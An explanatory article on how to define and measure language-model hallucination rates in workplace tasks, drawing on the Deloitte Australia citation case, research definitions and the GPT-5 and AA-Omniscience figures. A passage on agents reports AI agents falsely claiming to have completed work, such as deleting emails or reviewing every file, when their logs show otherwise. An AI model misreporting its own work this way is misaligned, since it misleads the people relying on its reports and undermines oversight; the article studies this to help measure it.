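# Measuring Hallucination Rates of Language Models on Workplace Tasks

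## Language models at work and why employers want an error rate

A language model is a computer program that writes text by calculating which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. Employees use language models through products like ChatGPT to summarise meetings, draft reports and answer questions. The text usually reads well, but some of it is false. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, though researchers disagree about exactly what the term covers. A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations, or of outputs containing them, divided by a stated total. Employers want this figure because errors in fluent text are hard to spot by reading, and checking every line can take as much time as the tool saves.

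### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000 (US$290,000), to review the IT system that automates penalties in the country's welfare system. The 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors. The first he noticed was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a title outside her field. He suspected that AI had made it up.

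Rudge caught the error because he knew the field. The department's staff had looked over the footnotes on 1 July, three days before delivery. They listed twelve formatting problems, mostly broken links, according to emails the department released under freedom-of-information law (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). None of the twelve was about whether a cited work existed.

In a letter of 2 September 2025, later released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said that near the end of the project its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used the tools to shorten an existing summary of a court case, and to complete and format the report's citations. For the citations, they gave the tools the full source list, the drafts and an instruction to follow a style guide. Deloitte confirmed that the tools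 had introduced errors into the citations, and said that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. It did not explain where the invented quotation came from. Six weeks later, in an apology to the head of the department, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

The firm refunded a little over A$97,000, less than a quarter of the contract, a department spokesperson told CFO Dive. Deloitte said in the revised version that its corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations (quoted in Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*), and the department agreed. But Rudge thought the false quotation was serious because the report was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law. The publication page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted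 Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections on 3 February 2026, after the October 2025 revision.

A similar case arose a year later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that Western Australia's government is seeking a refund from Deloitte for a A$166,000 study of university mergers that cited nonexistent sources. An appendix also gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when they add up to A$659 million, though a human could have made that error. The rival firms KPMG and PwC had similar trouble in 2026. Cases like these show that the problem occurs in paid professional work, but not how often, because newspapers do not cover reports whose references are sound.

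### Prompts, context and the kinds of tool

The prompt is the text that a user gives a model, such as a question or an instruction. The context is everything the model is given to write a response: the prompt, the earlier conversation, any instructions from the software's maker and any supplied documents. Apart from the context, the model can use only what it learned in training, which is stored in numbers called parameters.

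A chatbot responds to messages in a conversation. A document assistant works on supplied material, such as a contract or a recording of a call. An agent carries out a series of steps with other software, such as opening web pages, editing files or sending messages, and the result of each step enters the context for the next. Many products do all three, so the labels describe uses more than pieces of software. The distinction matters for errors because an agent may act on a false statement by itself, while a chatbot's false statement stays on the screen until somebody acts on it. *HalluClear* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, describes an agent that had copied a web address and later needed it again. The summary of its earlier steps no longer contained the address, and the agent invented one.

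Few companies could fit all their files into one context, so many tools use retrieval: a program searches a store of documents and copies the passages it finds into the context. If the search misses the right passage, the model cannot use it. In a test case from *MemFail* (2026), the store included a note that a woman writes postcards to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown. The search instead returned vaguer notes about "certain visits to places". When asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the model answered "maybe", although the store held enough to answer no. The search caused this error, and a better model would have been missing the same note.

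What counts as a correct output depends on the task. In a grounded task, material supplied to the model must support the output. For example, an employee might supply a meeting transcript and ask for a list of decisions and who is responsible for each. If the list assigns the budget to someone whom the transcript never connects with it, the statement is unsupported, even if that person did take on the budget a week later. For an open question, the user supplies no such material, and the model answers from training or by searching. If a personnel officer asks how many weeks' notice the law requires before a redundancy, the answer must match current law.

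*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of models answering an open question incorrectly. In May 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web. Each gave a different title that was plausible for a computer scientist but wrong.

Deloitte's citation job shows how a single prompt can be partly grounded and partly not. The staff supplied a source list, which made the task grounded. But they asked the tools to complete the citations, and where a list lacks a publisher or page number, a model can fill it in only from training. Without the list and the exact prompt, an outsider cannot tell whether the tools contradicted correct information in the list or filled gaps in it.

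### Why fluent text can be false

Developers first pretrain a language model, which teaches it to reproduce the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text. They then adjust it in post-training to be useful and make fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining creates a tendency to err and that current post-training methods fail to remove it.

Their argument about pretraining starts from a simpler task. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and sort them using the model's own probabilities: whatever the model rates as likely enough goes in the valid pile. Some statements will land in the wrong pile. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in the text a model generates is tied to the share it mis-sorts:

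error rate ≥ 2 × mis-sorting rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from its training text. Both correction terms are small in the cases that matter. A person has one birthday and 364 plausible wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and δ tends to be small after pretraining. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that rarely appears in its training text and will be bad at telling the correct date from wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a newly pretrained model will hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

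A finished product can still avoid hallucination under this result, because a model that always abstains, by declining to answer or saying it does not know, makes no such errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews explanations for hallucination, including a stronger theorem from Xu and colleagues in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The theorem implies that the rate will not be zero everywhere, but employers cannot use it to estimate the rate for a task such as summarizing meetings.

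Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training fails to teach models to abstain because of benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has one chance in ten of being right, guessing earns a tenth of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing. Developers who tune a model for high scores will therefore tend to get one that guesses. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in May 2025, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Buyers should know that a model can rise in benchmark rankings while hallucinating more often.

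Models often fail to produce facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. (A model may be able to say which band first played at the Boardwalk club but not where Oasis first played, or the reverse.) GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33% without "thinking", the intermediate working that many models can produce before an answer. Across the study, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Storage was nearly complete partly because the facts came from Wikipedia,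 which developers are likely to favour in training. A model may not have stored the facts in a company's price list at all.

Models also make mistakes when they know the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues observe in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) that many models, asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. They do so because short distances and walking go together in so much of the training text. On 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, and with web search off, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers wrote the questions to mislead, so these rates don't show how often models make mistakes in ordinary office work. In a companion test, the models had to pick which of two similar scientists fitted a description. They often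 chose wrongly even when they had correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts, so ignorance doesn't explain the errors in those cases. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compares such errors to the way people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah.

When a model lacks a fact, an employer can fix the problem by supplying the right document. This helps less when the model already has the document in its context but follows a familiar pattern instead, so the error rate on grounded tasks, where the model works from supplied documents, needs to be measured separately.

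### Who uses the rate, and how it reaches them

A buyer choosing between two tools for summarising client calls wants to know which one hallucinates less. The comparison is fair only if both tools summarise the same calls and one judge, either a person or a model, marks the errors in both sets of summaries.

Managers can use the error rate to decide how much of a tool's output to check. Suppose a tool drafts 500 summaries a month and 2% contain a hallucination. Without checks, about ten faulty summaries go out each month. Whether that justifies checking all 500 against the recordings depends on how much harm a faulty one does, which is little for an internal note but possibly a great deal for advice to a client. Jack Castonguay, a professor of accounting at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that firms should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. That is sensible when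 nobody has measured the tool's error rate. But supervisors have usually learned from experience where interns go wrong, and with a new tool they would need error rates for each kind of task instead.

An employee with limited time can use the error rate for similar drafts to estimate how likely hers is to be wrong, and so decide whether checking it against the sources is worth ten minutes. She can't determine from the rate whether her particular draft is wrong.

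Several steps connect a model to any of these decisions. The model produces an output, a judge decides which parts are wrong, somebody turns the errors into a rate, people form a belief about the tool, and they act on it. The Deloitte case shows how much can go wrong at each step. After the press enquiries, department staff went through the references and marked each one "Accurate" or "Review required". They used the second label both for books that do not exist and for a wrong year of publication. The footnotes cited an Ombudsman's report as number 3 when it was number 2, and staff marked it "Review required" in three footnotes and "Accurate" in two others. Software judges also make mistakes. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the checking step flagged 606 claims, of which 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were the checker's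 own mistakes.

Rudge's "up to 20 errors" becomes a rate only when divided by a total, and the rate would differ depending on whether that total was the 237 pages, the 141 numbered footnotes or the smaller number of distinct sources. Trust in a tool is a belief about it, and nobody at the department waited for a rate before forming one. On the morning of 27 August 2025, a deputy secretary wrote to Deloitte about the damage to confidence in the report's findings and in the wider programme of reviews, most of which had nothing to do with footnotes. Reliance, meaning what people then do with the output, changed the same day, and by mid-afternoon she had asked for a check of every reference and a personal assurance that somebody would verify the report before it came back.

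## What counts as a hallucination in a piece of work

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a statement that the supplied material does not support, a statement that is false about the world, or a false statement made with confidence. Evaluators have to choose a definition before they count errors. A statement can meet one definition but not another, so two careful evaluators can report different rates for the same tool.

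### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if the supplied material supports it, and factual if it is true. Suppose a sales director misreads a slide that shows third-quarter revenue of £2.4 million and tells a meeting it was £2.1 million. A model summarises the transcript and writes "Third-quarter revenue was £2.1 million", which is faithful but not factual. "The sales director put third-quarter revenue at £2.1 million" would have been both. The model also writes "The financial year ends in March", which is factual but not faithful, because nobody at the meeting mentioned it.

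The term originally concerned faithfulness to a source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied it to any words in a news summary that the article did not support. Maynez and colleagues called a hallucination intrinsic if it garbled material from the article and extrinsic if it added something from outside. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article didn't give the year. They thought true additions like this were acceptable, but over 90% of the extrinsic additions they found were wrong.

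Researchers still disagree about whether a true statement counts as a hallucination when the model adds it without support. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, counts a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the model's training data supports it. An employer could hardly apply that rule, since outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models. *HAD* (2025) combines the two older senses and counts output as a hallucination if it seems credible but is either factually wrong or unfaithful to the context. How much a true addition matters at work depends on the document. It may improve a client briefing, but it makes minutes inaccurate because they are a record of what people said.

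Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose that evaluators settle such questions in advance by specifying which reference determines what is true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence if two conflict. In their example, a model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. That answer is wrong if the reference is the passage, but right if the reference is the real world. Under their definition, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the chosen reference. A claim is "unknown" if the reference doesn't establish whether it is true or false, so an evaluator who wants to count unsupported additions to meeting minutes as hallucinations needs a further rule.

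### Confident error and expressed uncertainty

Under the confident-error definition, a wrong answer counts as a hallucination only if the model gives no sign of doubt. Hazel Kim and colleagues argue for this definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026). They audited 91 papers about text, all with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to its source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

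They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The group was small, and its members answered as researchers, who want to know why a model fails, while an employer may care more about the consequences.

Kim and colleagues divide confident errors further, by whether the model can reach the right answer at all. If rewording the question brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If no rewording does, they call it a confabulation. Their recommended labelling goes like this:

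1. Ask the model the original question. If the answer is right, stop.
2. Write about ten paraphrases that keep the meaning and add no hints. Put each to the model, with the randomness of its output set to zero or low.
3. If any answer is right, label the question a semantic illusion.
4. If no answer is right but at least one expresses doubt, label the question expressed uncertainty.
5. If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, label the question a confabulation.

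The full experiment used 30 paraphrases, along with different instructions and randomness settings. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels from all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Extra paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the confabulation count is an upper limit on the number of answers the model cannot produce. Ten is close to the minimum because, for the median semantic illusion, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 13% of the paraphrases correctly. If tries were independent, the model would miss such an answer on all ten paraphrases about a quarter of the time.

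Distinguishing semantic illusions from confabulations could help an employer choose a remedy, because rewording a standard prompt is cheaper than building a document store. Correction methods based on the model's uncertainty fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that brought in outside knowledge fixed about 20% of the confabulations.

However, each label describes a question, not the answer somebody received. A model may answer the original question wrongly with full confidence, then express doubt when a different instruction invites it to. The question is then labelled "expressed uncertainty", although the person who asked it saw no doubt. This affects one of the study's most striking results. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the questions the models had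 got wrong, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The models could express doubt when invited, but they may not do so in ordinary use. The main experiments also used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia questions without documents. An evaluator of office work should therefore label the answer the employee got, then use paraphrases to diagnose errors.

### The case for a narrow definition and for a broad one

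The best argument for counting only confident errors as hallucinations is that they give the reader no warning. If a model writes "The deadline is 4 May" instead of "I think the deadline is 4 May, but please check", the employee has no reason to check the date. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) treats a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis offered for consideration. It compares the model to a doctor, whom patients trust for separating firm diagnoses from guesses, not for knowing everything.

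They add that if every error counts, a developer may have to suppress many good answers to lower the rate. In their simulation of a model that was wrong 25% of the time, cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Kim and colleagues found a related problem with software that detects hallucinations. On average, seven detectors based on uncertainty gave higher hallucination scores to questions labelled "expressed uncertainty" (0.61 out of 1) than to confabulations (0.54) or semantic illusions (0.43). If errors that the model flagged as uncertain count as hallucinations, such a detector can score well by finding errors that readers already had reason to doubt.

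An evaluator should accept a hedge only when it is attached to a particular claim. Otherwise a model could escape blame by hedging everything, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that uniform hedging is useless. If a model claims 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, its stated confidence is accurate overall but doesn't help a user find the wrong answers. A notice at the foot of the screen that AI can make mistakes should not excuse an error either. Even a model that hedges well will sometimes give a wrong answer confidently, which Yona and colleagues call an "honest mistake", and those errors still count.

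The best argument for a broad definition is that any error causes problems for the employee. If a payroll clerk uses a wrong tax threshold from the model, the payslip is wrong even if the model introduced the threshold with "I believe". Liu, Gangal and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that cannot find the button to submit a web form. If the agent says it is unsure how to continue, it avoids a false statement, but it still hasn't submitted the form.

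Narrow definitions of hallucination also benefit companies that sell AI tools. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an early test of legal research tools, reports that LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". The claim was true at most in the sense that the links led to real documents. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, the company's tool offered a real case by another judge. The researchers therefore counted a response as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support its claims.

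Other definitions are much broader. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) includes unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions among its seven categories of medical hallucination. A single rate built from all seven would be hard to act on, because someone who learns that 8% of outputs "hallucinate" wouldn't know whether to check the citations, replace an old document or rewrite the prompt.

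Evaluators can satisfy both sides by recording every error and noting which ones came with a warning. The remaining disagreement is about which errors to call hallucinations. For workplace measurement, it makes sense to call a statement a hallucination if it is false or unsupported and the model makes it without signalling doubt. This definition covers failures of both faithfulness and factuality. Hedged errors, omissions and poor methods still matter, but they belong in separate counts.

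### Workplace cases

An invented citation is a hallucination under all of these definitions if the model gives it without a hedge, but some citations are only partly invented. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Some of these citations matched no case at all, while others joined the name of one case to the reference number of another. For example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" gives the reference number of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* When the researchers had GPT-5.1 draft legal documents from 92 prompts, 6.57% of its citations had one of these two faults. They call this a lower bound because they did not count real cases that failed to support the argument.

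**A real citation that does not support the claim** passes a check that only confirms the source exists. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, imagine someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks if they have 30 days to appeal. A model could answer "yes" and cite a genuine rule about appeal deadlines, but the next provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This mistake would only make the person hurry, whereas telling someone they have 60 days when they have 30 could make them miss the deadline.

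It helps to treat a citation as a separate claim that the source supports the statement. That claim can be false even when the statement is true. *Hallucination-Free?* gives the example of a correct sentence about the right to same-sex marriage that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

**An opinion reported as fact** is mainly a failure of faithfulness. Suppose a supplier writes in an email that its platform is the most secure on the market, and the model's summary reads "The platform is the most secure on the market". The email supports only the claim that the supplier said so. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports that tools tested on newsroom documents often dropped attribution in this way. An evaluator who checks faithfulness can mark the sentence unsupported straight away, whereas one who counts only false statements would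 first have to find out which platform is the most secure.

**An omitted caveat** is not itself a statement. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), a study of hospital discharge instructions, distinguishes omissions, which leave out information the patient needs, from hallucinations, which add information the reference text does not support. But omitting a caveat can make the remaining sentence too broad. If a trial tested a drug only in adults under 50, "the drug works" goes beyond the evidence.

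*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew conclusions that were too broad in 26 to 73% of cases. Such a conclusion counts as a hallucination because the source does not support it. If a summary leaves something out but the source supports every sentence that remains, the evaluator should record an omission instead.

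**A wrong spreadsheet formula** is harder to classify, because a formula is an instruction to software. Suppose a model writes one that adds rows 2 to 11 and misses row 12. Liu, Gangal and colleagues would call this a hallucination if the model represented the sheet incorrectly, and a planning error if it represented the sheet correctly but chose a bad method. Someone looking at the finished sheet can't tell which happened, but can more easily judge what the sheet presents as true. If the cell next to the formula is labelled "Total costs", the labelled number is a false claim, and the evaluator should count it as a hallucination. A formula that returns an error message is an ordinary fault, because it presents no claim.

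A model can report an outdated source correctly and still give a wrong answer. Suppose an assistant relies on a 2023 staff handbook and tells an employee that she gets 20 days' leave, when the company has since raised the allowance to 25. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), a study by public broadcasters in which journalists graded more than 3,000 AI answers, included outdated information among major accuracy issues. An employer who wants to know whether staff get right answers should also count outdated answers as errors, judging them against current policy. An employer who is comparing two models on the same handbook should judge against the handbook, since neither model is responsible for its age.

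**An agent's false report that it finished a step** can be checked against its activity log. In one test in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clear out a Gmail account. It used up its query quota, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this behaviour by asking twelve models to review sets of files, in 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though the researchers counted a file as opened if a single distinctive line from it had reached the model. The agent falsely claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%.

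Smyth and colleagues call the agent's explicit false claims "overclaims" and distinguish them from hallucinations because the agent's own records contain the evidence against them. That distinction is useful to developers, but for the employee who reads the report, an overclaim is a false statement presented as fact, so it should count as a hallucination. The evaluator doesn't need to decide whether the agent meant to deceive.

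Failing to mention a gap in the work is closer to omitting a caveat than to making a false claim, and counting it as a hallucination can reverse a comparison between models. Claude Opus 5 made an explicit false claim in 36 of 100 runs, and Grok-4.6 did so in 8 of 100. If unmentioned gaps also count, Opus 5 stays at 36 and Grok-4.6 rises to 62.

**An invented detail in requested fiction** is not a hallucination, because the model does not present it as fact. Yona and colleagues also leave creative work out of their argument, but their reason is that invention is wanted there. Fiction written for work often includes claims about the real world, however. A manager might ask for an imaginary customer complaint to use in training. The customer's name and order number can be invented, but if a sentence misstates how long the law gives customers to return goods, the evaluator should count it as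 a hallucination, because trainees will learn a false rule.

### An illustrative coding rule

The rule below is an illustration and not an established standard. Nobody has tested whether different evaluators would apply it in the same way.

Before reading any output, the evaluator writes down the reference for the task. This may be the supplied documents, the facts on a stated date or an agent's activity log. If there is more than one reference, the evaluator also notes which one wins in a conflict. The next step is to split the output into claims, treating each citation as a claim of its own and skipping details that belong to requested fiction. The question for each claim is: **does the output present this as fact, and does the reference support it?**

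| Category | When to use it | Example | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The reference contains the claim, or the claim follows from it | A decision that appears in the transcript | No |
| Contradicted | The reference shows that the claim is false | An agent reports deleting emails, but its log shows no deletions | Yes |
| Unsupported | The task requires support from the reference, which has none | A supplier's opinion restated as fact | Yes |
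| Wrongly sourced | The cited source does not exist or does not support the statement | A real rule that does not apply to the case | Yes |
| Flagged | The claim is false or unsupported, but the output attaches doubt to it | "Possibly 30 days, but please check" | No, count separately |
| Unresolved | The evidence is missing or conflicting, and the task does not require support from supplied material | A market forecast on which experts disagree | No, count separately |

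Omissions and faults that make no claim, such as a broken formula, go on a separate list for the whole output.

Severity needs its own score, because the category says little about the harm. Hagar and colleagues used a scale of mild, moderate and alarming, which grades how far a statement departs from the truth. For an employer, the consequences are a better guide. Taranukhin and Shwartz call a legal claim consequential if changing whether it is true would plausibly change what the user does, and the same test works for other kinds of work:

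- **Minor:** correcting the error would not change what anyone does. An example is a wrong page number in a reference to the right report.
- **Moderate:** the error could cause rework or a poor decision that the employer can still reverse, such as assigning a task to the wrong person.
- **Serious:** the error could cause harm or loss that is hard to undo, such as a missed legal deadline or a wrong dose.

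Under this rule, the sentence "Third-quarter revenue was £2.1 million" is supported if the reference is the meeting transcript but contradicted if the reference is the company's accounts. That contradiction is a serious error if the summary is going to investors.

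## What a hallucination rate counts and what it is divided by

To calculate a hallucination rate, an evaluator counts the hallucinations in a set of outputs and divides by a total. The same ten answers can give a rate of 10% or 40%, depending on which total the evaluator picks. Published figures often omit the total, or a news story leaves it out.

### Six rates from ten answers

In a hypothetical test, an employer asks an assistant ten questions about staff policy. An evaluator counts the claims in each answer and marks which ones are hallucinations. She also grades whether each answer answers the question correctly.

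| Question | Claims | Hallucinated claims | Worst error | Grade of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 19 in total | 0 | None | All correct |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | Minor | Correct |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | None | Partly correct |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | Minor | Wrong |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | Major | Wrong |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 | None | Both abstentions |

In answer 5 the assistant gives the right leave allowance but the wrong number for the request form. In answer 7 it names the wrong floor for the payroll office. In answer 8 it mistakes an employee for a contractor, and so gets her notice period, holiday pay and pension wrong. These answers give at least six different rates:

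| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per claim | hallucinated claims ÷ all claims | 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5% |
| Per output | outputs with at least one hallucinated claim ÷ all outputs | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% |
| Per output, major errors only | outputs with at least one major hallucinated claim ÷ all outputs | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% |
| Per question | wrong answers ÷ all questions | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% |
| Per attempted answer | wrong answers ÷ (correct + partly correct + wrong) | 2 ÷ 8 = 25% |
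| Per question not answered correctly | wrong answers ÷ (partly correct + wrong + abstentions) | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |

An employee who has received an answer needs the rate per attempted answer, because she already knows that the assistant did not abstain. A manager who sends whole documents to clients cares more about the rate per output. The rate per claim helps in planning checks. At a rate of 12.5%, a checker will look at eight claims, on average, for each error she finds.

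The formulas leave some choices to the evaluator. If she doesn't count abstentions as outputs, the rate per output rises from 30% to 37.5%. The rate per claim depends on how she splits sentences. "The finance director approved the £40,000 budget on Tuesday" could be one claim or three (who, how much and when), so if only the day is wrong, the sentence has one error in either one claim or three. She could also average the separate rates for the eight answers, which gives 11.5% instead of 12.5%. All of these choices are acceptable, but a comparison between two tools is fair only if she makes the same ones for both.

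### GPT-5 on ChatGPT conversations, August 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document in which the company described its tests of a new model, gives two of these rates for the same responses. The prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, looked for major and minor factual errors. The results appear in a chart called *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

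| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The share of gpt-5-thinking's claims that were wrong (4.5%) is surprisingly close to the share of its responses that contained an error (4.8%). If 7.2 claims per response were correct, the average response contained about 7.5 claims (7.2 ÷ 0.955). If each claim independently had a 4.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 7.5 were right would be 0.955 to the power 7.5, or about 71%. About 29% of responses would then contain an error, far more than the 4.8% in the chart.

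Most of the gap probably arises because the 4.5% includes minor errors, while the 4.8% covers only responses with a major one. If about one incorrect claim in seven were major, 4.8% of responses would contain a major error even with independent errors.

Errors also cluster within responses. In the invented data, a single misunderstanding about an employee's status produced three false claims in answer 8 and didn't affect the other answers. An employer whose documents have to be right in every detail would need to know the share of responses with any error, but for GPT-5 the chart only places it between 4.8% and 34%. The GPT-5 figures work out at about 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses, so if no response had more than one, 34% would contain an error. The share would be as low as 4.8% only if all the incorrect claims fell in the responses with a major error. Each of those would then need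 about seven incorrect claims, which is hard to believe when a response averages between seven and eight claims in total.

The choice of rate also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking's share of incorrect claims was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of responses with a major error was 78% lower. o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with a major error (22.0% against 20.6%). These differences are small and may be noise, but o3 also made about one more claim per response, which gave each response more chances to contain an error.

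The two rates can move in opposite directions for one model. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.2 reported that about 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 7.3% of its responses had a major error. The rate per claim was a quarter of what it had been in August, while the rate per response was one and a half times as high. Longer responses or different prompts could explain part of this. In the original card's tests without browsing, charted in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, rates per claim ran from 0.8% to 37.7% across seven models and three sets of public prompts. Every model did worst on the set that asked for biographies.

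### The AA-Omniscience rate

The hallucination rate that news stories quote most readily for new models has a very different denominator. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the company Artificial Analysis. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The model gets no documents or search tool, and is told to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong.

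A grading model then puts each answer in one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is the last formula in the table of six:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

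Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, revising faulty ones and adding new ones. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The benchmark's own page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the same formula as before.

The formula leaves out correct answers. The rate measures how often a model makes something up, rather than admitting it doesn't have the answer, when it fails to answer correctly. A model that is usually right can therefore have a high rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5, at its maximum effort setting, a rate of 50%. Its net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, was 48. Together the two figures imply that it got about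 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate in late 2026, at 4%. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) writes that the model hallucinated at 4.2% on factual questions, which overstates how often it was wrong. The rate is divided only by the questions the model did not answer correctly. Voss reports that Carbon's rate was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly, so the denominator is at most 55% of the questions, and Carbon gave false answers to at most about 2.3% of all the questions.

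The 4.2% also applies only to Carbon's medium reasoning setting, under which Artificial Analysis lists the rate as 4%. In October, at the high setting, Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%.

Carbon's 4.2% and gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% are close, but they measure very different things. Carbon's rate is a share of the questions that a model without search failed to answer correctly, on a test meant to be answerable only by experts in the field. The gpt-5-thinking rate is a share of all the claims in responses to ordinary ChatGPT prompts, with search available. Neither could be converted into the other without the underlying counts.

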